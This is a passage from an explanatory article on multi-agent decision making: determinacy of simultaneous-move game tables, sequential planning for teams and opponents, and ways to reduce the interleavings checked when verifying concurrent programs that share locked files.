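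The hard part of the proof is showing that player 2 doesn't need to see player 1's move. Suppose player 2 has a good strategy for the turn-based version, with a reply to each of player 1's moves. Let R be the set of results that these replies can produce. Every row of the table contains a result in R, so player 1 can't guarantee a result outside R. Because the table is determined, player 2 must have a column whose results are all in R. Player 2 can play that column without seeing player 1's move, and any result will be one that its original strategy could also have produced.

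The condition can't be relaxed for tables in general. For every table that fails it and every nontrivial winning condition, Bordais and colleagues construct a game around that table in which neither player has a pure winning strategy. A failing table may still work in a particular game. The survival table above fails if its four results count as separate outcomes, yet its bounds met, because the bounds depend on one set of payoffs while determinacy has to hold for all of them. Determinacy is therefore more useful when a designer knows the rules of a protocol but not the agents' payoffs.

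Checking a table is usually feasible. A table with five moves on each side has at most 25 different results, and an ordinary computer can go through all of the about 34 million ways to divide them.

### A weaker condition for reaching a target

*Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) gives a looser test for games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. The defending player always has an optimal memoryless strategy in a finite game of this kind. The player trying to reach the target may not, as hide-or-run shows.

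A table can be tested by putting it into small games that have only a start, a target and a dead end. Some results send play back to the start, and each of the others leads to the target with a fixed probability and otherwise to the dead end. The table passes if the player who wants to reach the target has an optimal strategy in every such game. In any finite game built only from tables that pass, this player has an optimal memoryless strategy from every state. A computer can in principle decide whether a table passes.

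Every determined table passes, and so does the table for matching pennies, which the two-window snowball game also uses.

| Interaction at every state | Example | Memoryless strategy for reaching a target |
|---|---|---|
| Only one player has a choice | Chess | Optimal and pure |
| Determined | Vetoing plans | Optimal and pure |
| Passes the three-state test | Two windows | Optimal, but may need randomness |
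| None of these | Hide-or-run | May only come close to the value |

The 2022 paper *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games* uses the same condition for goals that a player must reach again and again.

If only some tables are determined, an analyst can impose turns at those states in the model and leave the others simultaneous. This doesn't change the value of a game about reaching a target, because the usual calculation updates each state using the value of a single round there, and in a determined table that value doesn't depend on who moves first. The analyst then has to solve simultaneous rounds only at the remaining states.

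### Planning for a team, one agent at a time

Order matters between opponents because one player maximises what the other minimises. Teammates maximise the same thing, and

$$\max_{a,b}\,q(a,b)\;=\;\max_a\,\max_b\,q(a,b)$$

for any score q. Suppose two robots score 3 points if both push a heavy box, 1 if both wait and 0 if only one pushes. A planner can consider the first robot's options and, for each, work out the second robot's best choice. Pushing leads to 3 points and waiting to 1, so it tells both to push, and they push at the same moment.

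*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends this to teams whose members see different things and can't communicate while they work. The planner gives each agent a decision rule that specifies an action for everything the agent may have seen and done so far. When it chooses the second agent's rule, it takes into account the first agent's rule but not what the first agent will see, so neither agent needs information it won't have. Peralez and colleagues prove that the best plan found this way is as good as the best found by choosing the rules together, whichever agent comes first.

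The saving in computation can be very large. Suppose each of five agents has eight possible histories and three actions. Each agent has 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules, which gives about 10¹⁹ combinations across the five. If the planner takes one agent at a time and uses a simple linear estimate of future scores, it can pick the best action for each history separately, which takes 24 comparisons per agent. Accurate planning needs many such estimates, and the plan has five times as many steps, so the whole problem remains hard even though each step takes little computation.

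Peralez and colleagues gave both versions of the same planning program one hour for each problem. On seven standard two-agent problems, planning for one agent at a time never scored worse than planning for both at once. In 100 steps of box-pushing, it scored 2,366, compared with 1,895 for planning both at once. With larger teams, the version that planned for all agents at once often ran out of time, for instance with five agents and only four steps. These scores are the best of three runs, so they don't show how much the results vary.

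*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) describes a method that needs less computation but guarantees less. It starts from a simple existing policy for the whole team. At each step, the first agent picks its best move, assuming everyone else will follow the old policy. The second agent does the same but takes the first agent's new choice into account, and so on. The team then makes all its moves at once. With ten agents and five moves each, the method compares 50 options instead of 9,765,625 combinations.

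The team's expected cost can't be higher than under the old policy, because each agent can keep its old move and switches only if that doesn't raise the expected cost, given what the earlier agents have chosen. Bertsekas extends the argument to the whole plan by working backwards from the last step.

But the method can miss improvements that require two agents to change together. If both robots start by waiting, pushing alone would lower the score from 1 to 0, so the first keeps waiting, and so does the second. Bertsekas thinks simple starting policies will rarely get stuck like this. That may be too optimistic for tasks like box-pushing, which depend on joint effort.

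Later agents also need to know what earlier ones have chosen. In an example by Bertsekas, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The penalty is 0 if they differ, 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. Under the old policy, both choose 0. The first agent switches to 1, and if the second knows this, it stays at 0 and there is no penalty. If the second doesn't know, it also switches, and the penalty rises from 1 to 2. So agents that do their own planning have to share their choices one after another before they act. *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (2020) applies the method to robots that carry out repairs with incomplete information and plan from a shared estimate of the situation.

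### Planning in order against an opponent

A planner can also take opponents one at a time if it fixes player 1's probabilities rather than the move itself. As in matching pennies, revealing only the probabilities doesn't lower player 1's expected payoff, so the model has turns but keeps the value of the simultaneous game. But player 1 now chooses among infinitely many sets of probabilities, so the analyst can't try them all.

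Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, use this idea for zero-sum games with a fixed number of rounds in which both players have private information. Their program stores player 2's worst-case replies as linear limits. It can then find player 1's probabilities by linear programming and handle player 2 in a second calculation. The real players still move simultaneously, and the method preserves the value of their game.

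On a ten-round version of adversarial tiger, a standard test problem, the new method took 287 seconds, compared with 7,648 for a program that treated both players together. An opponent who knew the new method's strategy could gain 0.02 from it, compared with 0.05 for the other program's strategy. But the new method was slower on a three-round recycling problem, taking 27 seconds compared with 5. On seven rounds of another problem it was almost four times as fast, but an opponent could gain slightly more from its strategy, 0.08 compared with 0.06.

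### Programs that share files

Much of a multi-agent system is ordinary code, such as the scripts that take locks and merge files. This code is hard to analyse because its steps can happen in so many orders. Two programs with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

In 1975 Richard Lipton showed how to ignore most of these orders. Suppose program A takes a lock and program B then does something else. B's step can't have needed that lock, so it would have had the same effect if it had come just before A took the lock. Similarly, an analyst can move A's release of the lock earlier, past B's steps. While A holds the lock, no other program can touch the file, so A's edits can move in either direction. The analyst can therefore treat everything from taking the lock to releasing it as an uninterrupted block. If each program's ten steps form two such blocks, only six orders remain.

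Treating each block as a single step loses no possible results if two conditions hold. First, every program must take the lock before it touches the file. If one script edits the file without the lock, its edit can land in the middle of another program's block, and the reduced model leaves out that case. Second, a program that starts a block must be able to finish it. If an analyst treated each dining philosopher's meal as one block, the model would show no deadlock, even though the philosophers could still reach one.

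Akash Lal and Thomas Reps published a different method in 2008. It limits how often control passes from one program to another, which programmers call a context switch. Suppose two programs each read a count of finished tasks from a shared file, add 1 and write the result back. The count starts at 0 and should end at 2. To check two rounds, in which each program gets two turns, the method works as follows:

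1. Guess what the file will contain when round 2 starts, say 1.
2. Run the first program through both of its turns. In round 1 it reads 0 and stops there. In round 2 it starts from the guessed file and overwrites it with 0 + 1 = 1.
3. Run the second program through both of its turns. In round 1 it reads 0 and writes 1. In round 2 it has nothing left to do.
4. Compare the guess with what the file contained at the end of round 1. Both are 1, so this run can really happen, and the final count is 1 instead of 2.

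If the guess had been 5, the comparison would have failed and the checker would have discarded the run. The checker covers every possible guess. It needs a separate copy of the shared data for each round, but it never has to track both programs' private data at once, so tools built for sequential programs can analyse the protocol.

Any error found this way is real, but finding none rules out errors only in runs within the limit. With a single switch, one program finishes before the other starts, and the count is correct. With two switches the error appears, but for two ten-step programs, a limit of two switches covers only 20 of the 184,756 possible orders of their steps. A fault that appears only when two programs hand a task over for the tenth time needs ten switches, so a search limited to five rounds, which allows nine, would miss it.

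Small limits catch many real errors. In 2007 Madanlal Musuvathi and Shaz Qadeer reported nine previously unknown bugs in real programs, each of which needed at most two interruptions of a running program to appear. But their search tried runs with few interruptions first, so it was likely to find bugs of this kind. Agents that pass work back and forth for hours may have errors that need many more interruptions to appear.

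### What a designer has to verify

| Method | What must be true of the real system | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Two turn-based bounds | The players are opponents, and both models contain all their moves | The real value lies outside the bounds |
| Determined tables | The table at every state lists every result that a pair of moves can have | The order of moves affects who wins |
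| Planning one teammate at a time | The agents share a goal, and each follows the rule or move chosen for it | The team does worse than it would without the plan |
| Treating locked steps as one block | Every program uses the lock, and every block can finish | The checker misses clashes and deadlocks |
| Limiting context switches | No serious error needs more switches than the limit | The checker reports no errors although one exists |

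Logs of real runs can show that a condition fails if they contain even one action that is missing from the model, or one write to a file by an agent that didn't hold its lock. But logs can't show that a condition will always hold, particularly for language models, which may do something new on the next run. It is safer to have ordinary software enforce the condition, as it could for the philosophers' forks. To enforce the limit on context switches, the software could stop a task once the agents have handed it over as many times as the checker covered.
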